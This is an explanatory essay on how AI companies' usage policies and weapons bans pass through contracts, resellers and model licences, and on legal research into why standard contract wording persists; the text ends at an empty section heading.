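# How AI Usage Policies and Contractual Safety Terms Spread, and Whether They Keep Up with Risk

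## What are AI safety terms, and where are they written?

AI safety terms are contract wording meant to prevent harmful use of an AI model. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, forbids its customers to design weapons with them, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, forbids malicious hacking. Rules like these appear in ordinary legal documents, which most customers accept with a click. In Europe and the United States, the companies largely choose the wording themselves. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to disclose their acceptable use policies, but it does not make them ban any particular use (Klyman, 2024, *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*). Chinese guidance from February 2024 goes further and lists 31 risks that developers must prohibit.

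AI safety terms appear in usage policies, in model licences and in contracts that a company negotiates with one business or government customer. The practical difference between these documents is who can change them later, and for whom.

### Three kinds of document

A usage policy, also called an acceptable-use policy, is a company's list of prohibited and conditional uses of its models. The developer drafts it alone and makes it binding by naming it in a contract. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the standard agreement for business customers, incorporates the usage policy. A business accepts the whole agreement, including the policy, when it consents online or first uses the service. Anthropic can change any of these terms without asking customers. An update takes effect 30 days after Anthropic posts it, or immediately if a change in the law prompted it. Updates also apply to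 existing customers, who can terminate the agreement if they object.

A model licence sets the terms under which someone may copy, run and change a released model. It matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the weights) other people can download and run on their own machines. Of the 30 developers whose policies Klyman collected in April 2024, 12 had released the weights of their flagship models. The licence relies on copyright, and the developer permits copying on certain conditions. A condition that forbids particular uses is called a behavioural-use clause. Some developers write their own licence and others use an existing one. BigScience, an international research coalition, released its language model BLOOM under a Responsible AI Licence (RAIL), one of a family of licences with behavioural-use clauses that each recipient must pass on to the next. A developer can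 attach a different licence to its next model, but people who obtained the earlier model normally keep its original terms.

Large buyers can negotiate their contracts. Their lawyers often start from the seller's standard form and change the terms their client cannot accept. Most later changes then require both sides' agreement, and any change applies only to that customer. For example, the reseller Carahsoft, which supplies software to US government agencies, offers a version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* that attaches the usage policy to each order, as it read when the order began. Anthropic may email the agency a new policy, but it does not take effect until the next order unless the agency buys more services in the meantime or the law requires the change. If the agency considers the change material, the two sides negotiate over it.

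Providers can also change the prohibitions for particular customers. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows the company to tailor restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) allows similar exceptions for approved partners, who may need written terms that cover only the approved use. The public list is therefore a default, and an outsider cannot tell from it what a particular ministry or company has agreed to.

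### What does not count as a safety term

Several other documents resemble safety terms but serve a different purpose. A developer publishes a model card alongside a model to describe its intended uses and the uses it was not built for. Klyman notes that model cards are not enforceable contracts and that licences and terms of service seldom refer to them. One exception is the Carahsoft version, in which Anthropic warrants to agencies that its services are meant to operate in line with the model cards. This promise binds the seller but does not restrict the user.

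Rules for a model's own behaviour are easy to confuse with usage policies, especially at Microsoft, which calls both a code of conduct. The Microsoft Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct binds customers to a list of duties and prohibitions. The Humanist AI Code of Conduct, a draft that the company's AI division published in September 2026, describes how Microsoft's models should behave, so no one outside the company can breach it. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reported that the draft is to guide model development from 2027.

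AI companies also use technical safeguards, such as classifiers, which are programs that screen prompts and answers and block some of them. What these safeguards block only partly matches what the contract prohibits. Anthropic tells users that a block does not by itself mean they have violated the policy, and it offers some security and life-science researchers access with adjusted safeguards. A request that the classifier fails to block can still breach the contract. Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms also prohibit attempts to get around their safeguards.

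### Boilerplate, incorporation by reference and flow-down

Boilerplate is standard wording that drafters reuse from one contract to the next with little or no negotiation. In Anthropic's commercial terms, for example, the clause that brings in the usage policy contains an aside that the policy "was previously referred to as the Acceptable Use Policy". The same aside appears in the Carahsoft version, in the terms for Claude on Amazon's cloud, and in the terms that Anthropic wrote for schools. In the liability section of the main terms, the Amazon version and the government version, a list numbered (I), (II), (III) and (IV) ends with an item (E), a harmless mistake that is hard to explain except by copying.

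Incorporation by reference means making another document part of a contract by naming it. The wording of the reference can determine which version of a prohibition applies. If the contract names the developer's policy as it may be updated, the customer's duties change when the developer changes the policy. If it names the policy as it stood on a given day, as the Carahsoft terms do, the duties stay the same until the next purchase.

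Flow-down is a duty to impose the same terms on one's own customers, or on later recipients of a model. Anthropic's (2024) terms for Claude on Google's cloud required the customer to use "reasonable efforts" to make its own users comply. The current commercial terms instead allow the customer "and its Users" to use the service only in compliance with the policy. Anthropic may suspend the customer if any user violates it, and the customer must defend Anthropic against third-party claims that arise from the violation. This gives the customer a good reason to pass the rules on, but the terms do not prescribe the wording, so it starts to vary at this stage.

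### One prohibition, from developer to end user

The ban on weapons development shows the variation clearly. Anthropic's version has six items, covering the design, manufacture and testing of weapons and explosives; software for targeting and fire control; fitting weapons to drones; illegal purchases and transfers; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and altering biological or chemical agents, for instance to make them deadlier or easier to spread.

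A business can buy Claude directly or through a cloud reseller. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud company, offers models from many developers on a service called Bedrock. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* names Anthropic as the seller of Claude and reproduces the August 2025 version of Anthropic's commercial terms, which anyone who uses Claude on Bedrock accepts. Those terms incorporate the usage policy, so all six items apply unchanged to Bedrock customers. The items are also up to date, because terms from 2025 can incorporate a policy from November 2026.

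AWS's own weapons rule is much narrower than Anthropic's. In its Responsible AI Policy, AWS (2025) forbids customers to use a model "to perform a lethal function in a weapon without human authorization or control". An engineer who designs a missile with a model's help, but leaves the firing to people, breaks Anthropic's rule but not this one. Both rules apply to Claude on Bedrock, so Anthropic's broader ban still holds there. But AWS itself sells Alibaba's Qwen models on the same service, and a customer who switches to one of those is subject to AWS's rule and any terms in the model's own licence file, but no longer to Anthropic's rule.

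Next in the chain is the application company, which builds a product on someone else's model. Some of these companies pass on terms only by linking to them. Hyland's *Additional AI Terms* (2026) consists of little more than two AWS web addresses, one for the AWS service terms and one for the Bedrock page. Hyland does not name the models it uses. If one of them were Claude, a customer looking for the weapons ban would have to go from Hyland's page to AWS's page, find Anthropic's terms there, and follow those to the usage policy. The links preserve all the terms, but probably few people would follow them to the end.

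IPsoft's *Generative AI* (2024), a contract attachment from a software company, links to the policies of Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere and adds its own list of restrictions. That list bans purposes that are "discriminatory, harassing, harmful or unethical" but has no specific weapons clause.

The search company DuckDuckGo wrote a more readable summary for its chat service Duck.ai, which offers models from several developers, including Anthropic. DuckDuckGo says in its *Duck.ai Privacy Policy and Terms of Service* that its terms "mirror" the developers' policies, but it reduces Anthropic's six items on weapons to a ban on "designing weapons, explosives, or other dangerous materials", in a list that also covers multi-level marketing and sports betting. The ban doesn't specifically mention targeting software, drones, or the testing or operation of weapons. DuckDuckGo also bans illegal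 and harmful uses in general and tells users that each developer's own policy applies to its models. A lawyer could therefore argue that the full prohibition still applies, although users who read only DuckDuckGo's terms would not find it there.

That user, the last in the chain, has agreed to terms with DuckDuckGo and may never have visited Anthropic's website. DuckDuckGo also removes IP addresses and other identifying metadata before it forwards prompts. If someone on Duck.ai asked Claude to help design a bomb, Anthropic could block the answer or contact DuckDuckGo, but it would have trouble finding the person. Whether Anthropic could enforce its policy against that person in court is a separate question.

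On other routes, the reseller's terms replace the developer's. Optro's *AI Acceptable Use Policies* (2026), a one-page table from another software company, directs customers to different documents depending on how Optro obtains the model. For OpenAI models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, it lists Microsoft's code of conduct and acceptable use policy, and for a testing feature listed under OpenAI itself, it lists OpenAI's usage policy. OpenAI explicitly bans "weapons development, procurement, or use", while the April 2025 version of Microsoft's code does not mention weapons. The code has broad bans on harm to people and society and specific bans on terrorist and violent content. These would cover a bomb plot, but it is unclear whether they would apply to a lawful arms manufacturer.

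Copies also go out of date. Databricks, a data-software company, keeps a PDF of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), effective that October, in its documentation. The copy's weapons line matches the current one, but the copy predates a rule that companies need OpenAI's prior approval to give third parties direct access to its models. Contrast Security, which sells security software, hosts an old copy of Anthropic's terms for Claude on Bedrock that still includes the "reasonable efforts" sentence, while AWS's page has the newer wording. IPsoft's attachment still names PaLM, a family of Google models that Gemini has long since replaced. Links would have avoided the first two problems but not the third, because somebody still has to notice that the list of suppliers has changed.

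### Hosted models and downloaded weights

For a hosted model, one run on the developer's or a cloud company's servers, the developer can replace the policy for nearly everyone on a single date. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced a new text on 8 October, to take effect on 12 November. From that day, the same prohibitions applied to people using the Claude app, businesses building on Claude and customers of the cloud resellers, apart from buyers with terms like Carahsoft's. DuckDuckGo had last updated its summary of the policy on 1 October, a week before the announcement, so the summary could be out of date once the new text took effect. The developer can also enforce the new rules by cutting off a customer who ignores them.

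Once someone has downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't cut off their access, and the licence that came with the weights usually stays as it was. The licence can refer to a policy on the developer's website, but a later edit to that policy may not bind someone who already has the model. Often the licence has no use restrictions to update. According to DuckDuckGo, two of the models on Duck.ai, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Google's Gemma 4, come under Apache 2.0, a general open-source licence without behavioural-use clauses. Someone who chats with GPT-OSS on Duck.ai has to follow Duck.ai's rule against designing weapons, but the Apache licence imposes no such rule on someone who downloads the model.

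A developer that discovers a new danger can rewrite its hosted policy within weeks, but older wording remains in resellers' documents, application companies' summaries, government orders and licences for models already released. Even the new policy may be mostly old text, since drafters copy from what they have. Do AI safety terms improve as the risks change, or do companies mainly reuse existing wording?

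## Why do standard contract terms outlast better alternatives?

Legal scholars have been asking a similar question about bonds, corporate charters and merger agreements since the 1990s. The parties to these contracts have good lawyers and a lot of money at stake, yet most of the wording comes from earlier deals. Standard economics makes this hard to explain. Investors should pay less for bonds with a clause that hurts them, which gives the company selling the bonds a reason to write a better one. Companies also differ, so their clauses should differ too. In *Precedent Terms*, Buccola and Hoffman ask why parties "cut-and-paste so much" if they can price terms this accurately.

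Most researchers still start from the answer that two law professors, Marcel Kahan and Michael Klausner, gave in the 1990s. In *Path Dependence in Corporate Contracting*, Kahan and Klausner (1996) accepted the orthodox explanation that terms often become and remain standard because their content suits most parties. But they argued that a term can also be worth using simply because other people use it. Today's wording then depends partly on what earlier drafters happened to choose, which they call path dependence.

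### What a term gains from being common

Learning benefits come from a term's past use. Earlier drafters have found its mistakes, courts have ruled on its meaning and validity, investors recognise it, and it is cheap to copy. Kahan and Klausner give the example of a company with several partly owned affiliates that must decide which of them may pursue a new business opportunity. The company could write a charter clause to fit its own structure, or it could omit the clause and accept the general rule of state law. The custom clause fits better, but it costs more to draft, it may contain an error, and a court might refuse to enforce it. Investors might also misprice the company's shares because the clause is unfamiliar.

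Network benefits come from other people using the term while the contract is in force. Video recorders, similarly, were worth more to each owner when many people had one, because more tapes were available. If many companies share a clause, more lawyers can advise on it, more analysts can value the securities, and courts keep interpreting it as business conditions change. A drafter therefore has to guess how many others will use the clause in later years.

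Learning benefits pass only from earlier users to later ones, while all current users of a term share its network benefits. In both cases, a drafter's choice changes what the term is worth to other people, but nobody pays the drafter for that effect, so companies that each choose sensibly can end up with a worse standard than they could have had.

### A worked example

Suppose, using purely illustrative numbers, that the content of an old clause is worth 100 to a drafter, and that the clause brings another 6 in learning benefits and 8 in network benefits. The content of a new clause is worth 110, but it costs 3 to draft and has no track record.

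| | Keep the old clause | Use the new clause |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone else keeps the old clause | 100 + 6 + 8 = 114 | 110 − 3 = 107 |
| Everyone else switches | 100 + 6 = 106 | 110 − 3 + 8 = 115 |

A drafter acting alone keeps the old clause, worth 114, because the new one would be worth only 107 despite its better content. If everyone else switches, the network benefits move to the new clause and the drafter should switch too. A joint switch at first raises the value only from 114 to 115. The gain grows later, as courts rule on the new clause and nobody has to draft it again. With the same learning benefits as the old clause, the new one would be worth 124.

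Until about 44% of users have switched to the new clause, each drafter does better by waiting. Suppose each clause's network benefits are proportional to its share of users, and let *s* be the share already using the new clause. The new clause is then worth 107 + 8*s* to the next drafter and the old one 114 − 8*s*, so the new clause is worth more once *s* passes 7/16.

Now suppose circumstances change and the old clause's content loses value. A lone drafter switches only when that value falls below 93, because 93 plus 14 in learning and network benefits equals 107. By then the new clause's content is 17 points better. If all the drafters could switch together, they would gain from doing so at any value below 101. Between 93 and 101, each drafter does better by keeping the old clause, even though this leaves them all worse off than if they had switched together. Kahan and Klausner make the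 same point without numbers, arguing that within "some threshold of adequacy", an existing term can be a barrier to improvement.

### How a poor term becomes standard

The falling value in the example represents an obsolete term, which was good when written but remains standard after business has changed. Kahan and Klausner describe two other possibilities. A term can be poor from the start and spread anyway, or it can suit most companies but also be used by some that need a different one.

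A poor term can spread through what economists call an information cascade. Suppose one drafter picks a clause after a quick look. A second has doubts about it but assumes the first had good reasons, and copies it. A third sees that two others have used it and copies it with more confidence. After fifty drafters have done this, the clause looks well tested, although perhaps only one of them judged it on its merits.

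Companies can all keep using the same clause when some would be better off with a different one, even if nobody misjudges the clause. A group of companies with unusual needs might do well with a second standard of their own. But the first to switch loses the network benefits of the common clause and gets none from the new one, so the second standard may never start.

Kahan and Klausner tested part of the theory on event risk covenants. These are bond clauses that let investors sell their bonds back to the company at face value after certain events, such as a takeover that adds a lot of debt. *The Strategy of Boilerplate* (Ahdieh 2006) describes how these covenants developed after the 1988 buyout of the food and tobacco company RJR Nabisco. The early standard covered only hostile takeovers, which suited managers. Drafters moved fairly quickly to a "dual trigger" version that protected investors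 more broadly.

Kahan and Klausner's study of these clauses, *Standardization and Innovation in Corporate Contracting (or the Economics of Boilerplate)* (1997), found "moderate to strong support" for learning or network benefits and for switching costs. It also found that underwriters, the banks that bring bonds to market, significantly influenced which clause a company chose. This evidence covers only one type of clause in one market. The standard did change within a few years, but Kahan and Klausner considered the later version flawed too.

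### The lawyer's interests and the client's

In the worked example, the drafter wants only the most valuable clause. Usually, though, a lawyer drafts for a client, and Kahan and Klausner give several reasons why the lawyer might prefer standard wording even when a custom clause would serve the client better.

Clients find it hard to judge a clause when they sign it, so they judge the lawyer later by how the clause turns out. They pay little attention to a clause that works, but one that fails can look like an obvious mistake in hindsight. Shareholders of a large company can also spread their risks over many investments, while a lawyer has only one career. A cautious lawyer may therefore give up some of the client's expected value for a more predictable result.

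Lawyers may stick with a common clause even when a new one is no riskier. Kahan and Klausner borrow a model from the economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein, in which people share the blame for a common mistake. A lawyer whose own invention fails looks incompetent, but only unlucky if the same clause fails in a hundred other lawyers' contracts. The model also implies that lawyers get more credit for succeeding with a common clause than with a new one, though Kahan and Klausner weren't sure that this holds for contracts.

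In a second model, by the economist Jeffrey Zwiebel, clients see only results and compare them across agents. Zwiebel gives the example of a fund manager who sold shares before the 1987 crash. Selling reduced the risk of large losses but raised the risk of doing much worse than rival funds. Most agents in the model stay with the standard choice. Those who innovate have either a very good reputation, which makes failure unlikely, or a very bad one, which gives them little to lose.

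If a lawyer in the worked example who adopts the new clause alone subtracts 5 for the risk of being blamed if it fails, the clause is worth only 102 to that lawyer. The value of the old clause's content then has to fall below 88, instead of 93, before anyone switches.

Some of the attachment to old terms may come from status quo bias, the tendency to prefer what one already has, rather than from calculation. In one experiment that Kahan and Klausner describe, researchers gave some participants a lottery ticket and others three dollars, then offered each a swap. At the end, 82% of those who started with a ticket had one, compared with 38% of those who started with cash. The two shares would have been about the same if what people started with had not affected their choices.

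Lottery tickets are very different from contracts, and Kahan and Klausner only conjectured that drafters treat standard terms as the status quo. *Default Pull*, a paper on how defaults affect preferences, describes more direct evidence. In a 1998 experiment by the legal scholar Russell Korobkin, law students advised clients on hypothetical contracts, and the legal default influenced their advice. Defaults also affect how people spend their own money. When full rights to sue after a car accident were the default in Pennsylvania, 75% of consumers paid to keep them. In New Jersey, where they were not the default, only 20% bought them.

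### Suspicion and free copying

The other party's possible reaction can also discourage someone from proposing a new clause. *On the Stickiness of Default Rules* (Ben-Shahar and Pottow, 2006) gives the example of an athlete negotiating with a team (retold in 坂井, 2009, *任意規定や雇用慣行の在り方が労働契約に与える影響*). The athlete would accept lower pay in return for protection against injury, and the team can bear that risk more easily, so the trade makes sense for both. But if such clauses are rare, the team may conclude that this athlete gets injured a lot and demand a larger pay cut than the clause is worth. The athlete expects this and so doesn't ask for the clause.

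If injury clauses were standard, an athlete who offered to give one up might also arouse suspicion. The offer could mean that the athlete rarely gets hurt or doesn't plan to try very hard.

Ahdieh extends the argument to changes that favour the other side. A borrower that offers lenders unusually generous protection may look creditworthy, but the lenders may also wonder why it can't borrow on normal terms and what else it has changed. A large enough concession outweighs this suspicion, so it mainly deters modest improvements. The argument assumes that the other side reads the contract and knows what is normal, so it should matter more in a negotiated government contract than in a usage policy that customers accept with a click.

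Lawyers can rarely get intellectual property rights in a new clause, so competitors can copy it for free. The legal scholar Kevin Davis argued that law firms, trade associations and other potential innovators therefore invest too little in new terms. In the worked example, only the first drafter pays the drafting cost of 3. Free copying makes switching easier, but it isn't enough on its own. The new clause is worth 110 to the first copier, still less than 114, and copying becomes worthwhile only after a quarter of the others have switched.

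Innovators can benefit in other ways. Bernstein's *Copying and Context*, a reply to Davis, argues that trade associations tie their standard contracts to other services for members. Outsiders can copy the words but don't get the full value, so members are willing to pay for revisions. *Contract as Swag* (Coyle and Green, 2020) found that companies and law firms give contracts away to improve their reputations, much as they give away branded water bottles. The startup incubator 500 Startups, for example, offers a free financing contract called the KISS, short for Keep It Simple Security. Reputation is a good reason to write a contract that people will notice, but a weaker reason to fix a clause that few people read.

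### When the harm falls on outsiders

In all these cases, a bad clause eventually harms the people who use it. If the old clause gets bad enough, its value to the drafter falls below 93 and the drafter switches. AI safety terms are different because they are largely meant to protect people who are not parties to the contract. Someone injured by a bomb that a customer designed with a model's help has no agreement with the developer and had no say in its weapons clause.

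Suppose the old clause in the example now permits harm worth 40 to outsiders, which the new clause would prevent. The total value to everyone is then 74 under the old clause and 107 under the new one. But the drafter doesn't bear the harm, so it still compares 114 with 107 and keeps the old clause, as it would even if the harm rose to 400.

The drafter would take the harm into account only to the extent that it bore some of it through lawsuits, fines or lost customers. If lawsuits shift 5 of the 40 onto the drafter, the old clause is worth 109 to it, which is still more than the 107 it would get by switching alone. It would switch alone only if it bore more than 7 of the 40.

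Coordination may not help either. Suppose the new clause's only advantage is that it protects outsiders, so its content is worth 100 to the drafter, the same as the old clause's. Even if everyone else switched, the old clause would be worth 106 to the drafter and the new one 105. Without any learning or network benefits, the drafter would still prefer the old clause, by 100 to 97. An industry meeting can solve a coordination problem, but here somebody has to either make the drafter bear the cost of the harm or require the better clause.

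In orthodox theory, as Kahan and Klausner set it out, well-informed parties write socially optimal contracts "unless externalities are present", meaning costs that fall on outsiders. Contract scholars often leave such costs aside because they expect other laws to deal with them. *Contract Theory and the Limits of Contract Law*, for example, argues that an analysis of contract law can assume firms do no harm to third parties, because environmental and antitrust laws regulate such harm. That assumption is reasonable for a factory's supply contract if pollution law works, but less so for AI usage policies, because the EU's AI Act leaves developers to decide which uses to prohibit.

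### Or do old terms simply work?

Perhaps standard terms last because they work well. The legal scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, whom Buccola and Hoffman cite as defenders of this view, argued that investors fully price the terms of corporate governance, and that firms that choose bad terms lose out in the competition for capital. Kahan and Klausner conceded that most standard terms seem to work reasonably well, and made no claim about the size of the effects they described. Existing court rulings on a term and familiarity with it are also real advantages. If the new clause's content in the example were worth 105 instead of 110, even switching together would bring only 110 at first, compared with 114 for staying.

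Ahdieh adds that large companies can afford to pay for a move to a better standard. Rival standards have sometimes coexisted in the same market, which makes network benefits a weaker barrier to switching.

One way to test the orthodox view is to see whether prices respond to contract terms. Kahan found in 1995 that investors priced several legal terms in bonds, but the test often gives no clear answer. Buccola and Hoffman describe a study of loan terms that exposed some lenders to a coercive kind of renegotiation known as an uptier. The stakes were high, and an unexpected change in what the contracts meant gave the researchers a good natural experiment. They still couldn't tell whether the market priced the exposure at all, because loan prices vary for so many other reasons.

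Buccola and Hoffman think many contract terms are never priced. Their example is a clause in large corporate loans that limits how much more interest the borrower may pay on later debt without raising the rate on the original loan. Both sides know that a limit of 0.5 percentage points is worse for lenders than 0.25, but neither can say how much the difference is worth. So the two sides argue from recent deals, and whoever wants to depart from those has to justify it. A term like this can stay near its old value even though nobody has shown that value is right.

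A more useful test is to watch how drafters respond when a term's quality changes but the number of other users doesn't, or the reverse. If content matters more, drafters should respond mainly to changes in quality, and those with different needs should choose different terms. If network benefits matter more, they should respond mainly to how many others use a term.

In *Network Effects in Corporate Governance*, Sanga (2020) ran a test of this kind on how companies choose their state of incorporation, which determines much of the law that governs them. Sanga studied over 22,000 American public companies from 1930 to 2010 and found that firms responded more to changes in each other's choices than to changes in the law. An unexpected legal shock eventually raised Delaware's share of companies from 30% to 74%, and Sanga attributes most of the rise to later firms following earlier ones. Sanga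 estimates that without switching costs, firms would have been five times as likely to move in response to a given change in the law.

This is good evidence that companies follow each other, but it doesn't show that they would be better off elsewhere. American firms once had a choice between two similar new business forms, and what they chose is evidence against a strong network effect. Most chose the limited liability company over the limited liability partnership, even though only the partnership drew on established partnership law.

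The timing of revisions can help distinguish these explanations. In the worked example, drafters who are waiting for each other should all revise soon after they learn that others will. *Revising Boilerplate* (Choi, Scott and Gulati, 2019) found that widespread change depends heavily on industry-wide events that signal other lawyers are likely to revise a clause. If drafters keep a clause because it is good enough, such a signal should make little difference. If they ignore the signal but revise as soon as a court makes them pay for the harm, the obstacle was probably the externality. None of these tests measures how much harm a clause allows. A usage policy could satisfy the developer and all its customers but fail to protect the people it was meant to protect, and neither prices nor drafting patterns would reveal that.

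## How do lawyers' drafting habits preserve old wording?

Many drafters probably never compare an old clause with a new one, because they start from an earlier contract and change only what someone raises. Kahan and Klausner assume that drafters make this comparison before deciding which clause to use.

### The first draft usually decides

In the 1990s, the American phone company Sprint promised ten regional partners that it would not compete with them in their areas. The contracts named the law that applied but didn't say which court would hear a lawsuit. When Sprint announced a merger with a rival, Nextel, in 2004, partners sued in both Delaware and Illinois. The cases became so complex and costly that Sprint Nextel ended them by buying eight of the ten partners, one of them for $4.3 billion. A choice-of-forum clause, which names the court or arbitrator for future disputes, would not have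 stopped the partners from suing over the merger, but it could have kept the lawsuits in one place.

These clauses are short, and American law students learn about them in their first year. Nyarko (2019), in *Stickiness and Incomplete Contracts*, tried to explain why so many contracts lack one. Nyarko collected the important contracts that companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission had to file from 2000 to 2016, then removed duplicates and amendments, leaving 507,852 contracts from 18,641 companies. A program trained on paragraphs that Nyarko had labelled by hand searched them for the clause. Only 44% had one, although 75% named the governing law.

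The 44% figure exaggerates the gap in negotiated deals because the filings include stock option and pension plans, which are among the least likely to have the clause. Where Nyarko could identify an outside law firm, 74% of the contracts had it, but about a quarter still did not.

Clients' needs don't seem to fully explain the difference, because similar contracts between the same companies are more likely to differ when different law firms draft them. Nyarko matched pairs of contracts with the same parties and, in stricter tests, the same type and industry. When one law firm drafted both contracts, the chance that only one had the clause was 13% to 23%, depending on the statistical model. When different firms drafted them, the chance was 15 to 23 percentage points higher, or roughly double. A change of general counsel, the head of a company's own legal department, usually made no detectable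 difference.

Companies might still choose law firms whose templates suit them. To check this, Nyarko looked at clients who had to find new lawyers because their law firms collapsed. A client that cared about the clause would have looked for a firm with the same practice, but the forced moves changed the contracts anyway. Nyarko also followed 49 partners from collapsed firms to their new ones. Partners who changed their practice on the clause were about as likely to keep their clients as partners who didn't.

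For deals with a law firm on each side, Nyarko compared the opening tenth of each contract with both firms' earlier work to find out which firm had supplied the first draft. The final contract had the clause 87% of the time when that firm's template included it, and 15% of the time when it didn't. The other firm's usual practice had almost no effect, so firms that normally included the clause apparently didn't ask for it when someone else's draft left it out. For example, the consulting company Huron used the same law firm to buy three businesses in 2007. A different firm represented each seller, yet the contracts are almost identical and none has the clause.

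Lawyers also didn't change their templates when choice-of-forum clauses became more valuable. From 2011, the Supreme Court made it harder to sue companies outside their home states, and in 2013 it told federal courts to enforce these clauses in nearly all cases. The share of contracts with the clause continued on its earlier trend. This is weaker evidence than the first-draft test, because the 2011 cases were about injuries. A lawyer could reasonably have thought that they changed little for contracts, although several law firms warned clients otherwise.

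Learning and network benefits don't explain these omissions well, since nobody can improve a clause that isn't there and companies that leave it out don't share any wording. A legal default can have a track record of its own, as in Kahan and Klausner's example of a company that relies on state law, but the default rules on where to sue were unclear. Cost isn't a good explanation either, since most companies in one survey spent less than an hour negotiating their dispute clauses. In *The (W)hole Story* (2019), a summary of the study, Nyarko reports that lawyers unanimously called the omission negligent and "borderline malpractice", including some who had left the clause out of their own deals, most likely without noticing.

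Lawyers pay more attention to terms with an obvious monetary value. Nyarko cites a study of merger agreements by Adam Badawi and Elisabeth de Fontenay, in which the first draft had little influence on break-up fees but more on clauses that are hard to value in money. A ban on designing weapons is also hard to value, so its original wording may persist in the same way.

In-house lawyers who maintain a single usage policy also work from a template, the current version. Anthropic's terms carry a misnumbered list from one version to another, which suggests that AI companies copy their own documents much as law firms do. But a policy's owner has no deal to close and can reread the whole text, so clumsy or outdated wording should be easier to catch than in a merger agreement that a law firm has reused many times. Missing rules are harder to catch, because a policy that omits a new danger has no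 bad sentence to correct and there is no opposing lawyer who might ask about the omission (though in Nyarko's data that lawyer rarely helped). Nyarko's result for general counsel is little evidence either way, because it measures their influence on deals between companies rather than how they write policies themselves.

### Forms or copying?

*The Form Knows Best* (Chowdhury, Chudkowski and Gulati, 2025) compares what American law schools teach about contracts with what senior lawyers said in more than 170 interviews, and identifies six myths. The lawyers worked on mergers, government bonds and leveraged loans, which are loans to companies that already have a lot of debt.

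| The myth | What the lawyers described |
|---|---|
| Words matter | Drafters repeat language that no longer has an agreed meaning |
| Case law is a sacred text | Most deal lawyers don't read cases or update contracts to reflect them |
| History is irrelevant | Lawyers copy clauses from earlier contracts without assessing them for each deal |
| Parties bargain over every term | Parties accept flawed clauses as part of the form, with no change in price |
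| Culture doesn't matter | Local culture, inertia and market norms shape the drafting |
| Every clause is tailored | Lawyers assemble terms from earlier deals, with little review, to finish quickly |

Replying in *The Form Is Copy-and-Pasted, and So Is Everything Else*, the contract-drafting specialist Ken Adams accepts most of this picture but thinks the last four myths are one, the belief that lawyers tailor every clause. Adams also thinks copying explains the evidence better than forms do, since somebody could write a good form from scratch. Everyday commercial contracts depend less on forms than merger or bond contracts do, but their drafters still paste from whatever earlier contract is at hand. After several generations of copying, nobody working on a contract can explain all of it, and people are nervous about deleting what they don't understand.

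If lawyers follow a form, correcting it will correct later contracts. But if they copy from whichever old contract is at hand, the old wording survives in thousands of files and can return after the form has changed. Nyarko's data support both accounts. A law firm's template strongly predicts a contract's terms, but even contracts that one firm drafted for the same parties often differed, which wouldn't happen if everyone used a single up-to-date form.

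The interviews probably make drafting look worse than it is. As Adams notes, they came from research on clauses that scholars had already identified as problematic, so lawyers were often explaining known failures. West (2025), in *The Form Doesn't Know Anything*, objects that merger lawyers don't treat forms as sacred. They comment as little as possible on the other side's form because of how such deals are negotiated, and one side's bad boilerplate may suit the other. West also doubts that lawyers ignore the courts as much as some interviewees suggested, because many keep up through blogs and bar association meetings even if they don't read the cases. Adams is more sympathetic to the complaint about copying, but also runs a business that develops contract templates.

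Adams also rejects the common defence that courts have tested the old wording. *Lawyers Pay Attention to Caselaw, Unless They Don't* argues that language usually ends up in court because it was unclear, so a drafter would do better to write something clearer. This is a fair criticism of the original wording, but once a court has settled what a phrase means, later users do gain a learning benefit. The defence is much weaker when the lawyers who rely on it haven't read the ruling.

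### Fear of blame

Lawyers who do notice a bad clause may still leave it alone for fear of being blamed if their own wording fails. In a passage Adams quotes in *Dysfunction in Contract Drafting*, the legal scholars Mitu Gulati and Robert Scott suggest that lawyers also hesitate because they would have to explain the change to clients whose existing contracts still contain the risky version. Gulati and Scott's study of an obscure clause in government bonds, *The Three and a Half Minute Transaction*, reports that drafters made no attempt to clarify the clause in over 90% of the contracts that followed a troubling court ruling.

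However, fear of blame doesn't explain Nyarko's results. Adding a standard choice-of-forum clause carries little risk, and lawyers who regard its absence as near-malpractice should be afraid to leave it out. Fear of blame should matter more when lawyers have to rewrite an existing clause.

In *Revising Boilerplate*, Choi and colleagues tested whether contract wording lasts because lawyers and bankers care more about finishing the deal than about the client's long-term interests. They studied the no-recourse clause, which is meant to stop people with a claim against a company from suing its owners. The standard clause left owners exposed to some claims that weren't based on the contract itself, and court rulings gave owners reason to want a stronger clause. The sample contained over 600 private equity contracts and public company bonds from 2005 to mid-2019, according to the researchers' 2019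 summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

They expected lawyers to serve clients better in private deals. A private equity firm presumably watches this clause closely, because it is one of the owners the clause protects. Revisions did spread further in private deals than in public bonds, as they should have if short-sighted agents were the problem. Large law firms also seemed to speed up the change, perhaps because they could coordinate a move to a new standard.

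But bonds also differ from loans in that investors trade them and want wording they recognise. In a 2025 post on the blog Credit Slips, Gulati quotes a lawyer at a leading London firm who compared bonds to Mars Bars, which are "mass produced, fungible, and tradeable", and loans to bespoke cakes. Choi, Gulati and colleagues (2023), in *Contract Production in M&A Markets*, likewise observe that everyone in large bond markets uses the standard form despite its known drawbacks. So bonds may have changed less because uniform wording matters more to their investors, even if bond lawyers were as careful as loan lawyers. Choi and colleagues call the no-recourse study preliminary, and it can't separate the effect of lawyers' care from that of the demand for uniform wording.

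An in-house lawyer has one employer, who will still be there when a clause fails, so the lawyer should revise sooner, more like counsel in the private deals. Lawyers who revise a usage policy also have less trouble explaining the change to people stuck with the old wording, because an update normally covers existing customers too.

An in-house lawyer could still be cautious because the company's policy can be compared with those of its rivals. If the policy resembles theirs, the lawyer can call it standard practice after an accident, whereas an unusual ban that drives away customers is harder to defend. Even a lawyer who serves the company perfectly has little reason to protect outsiders if the company doesn't pay for the harm they suffer.

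### Old deals as arguments

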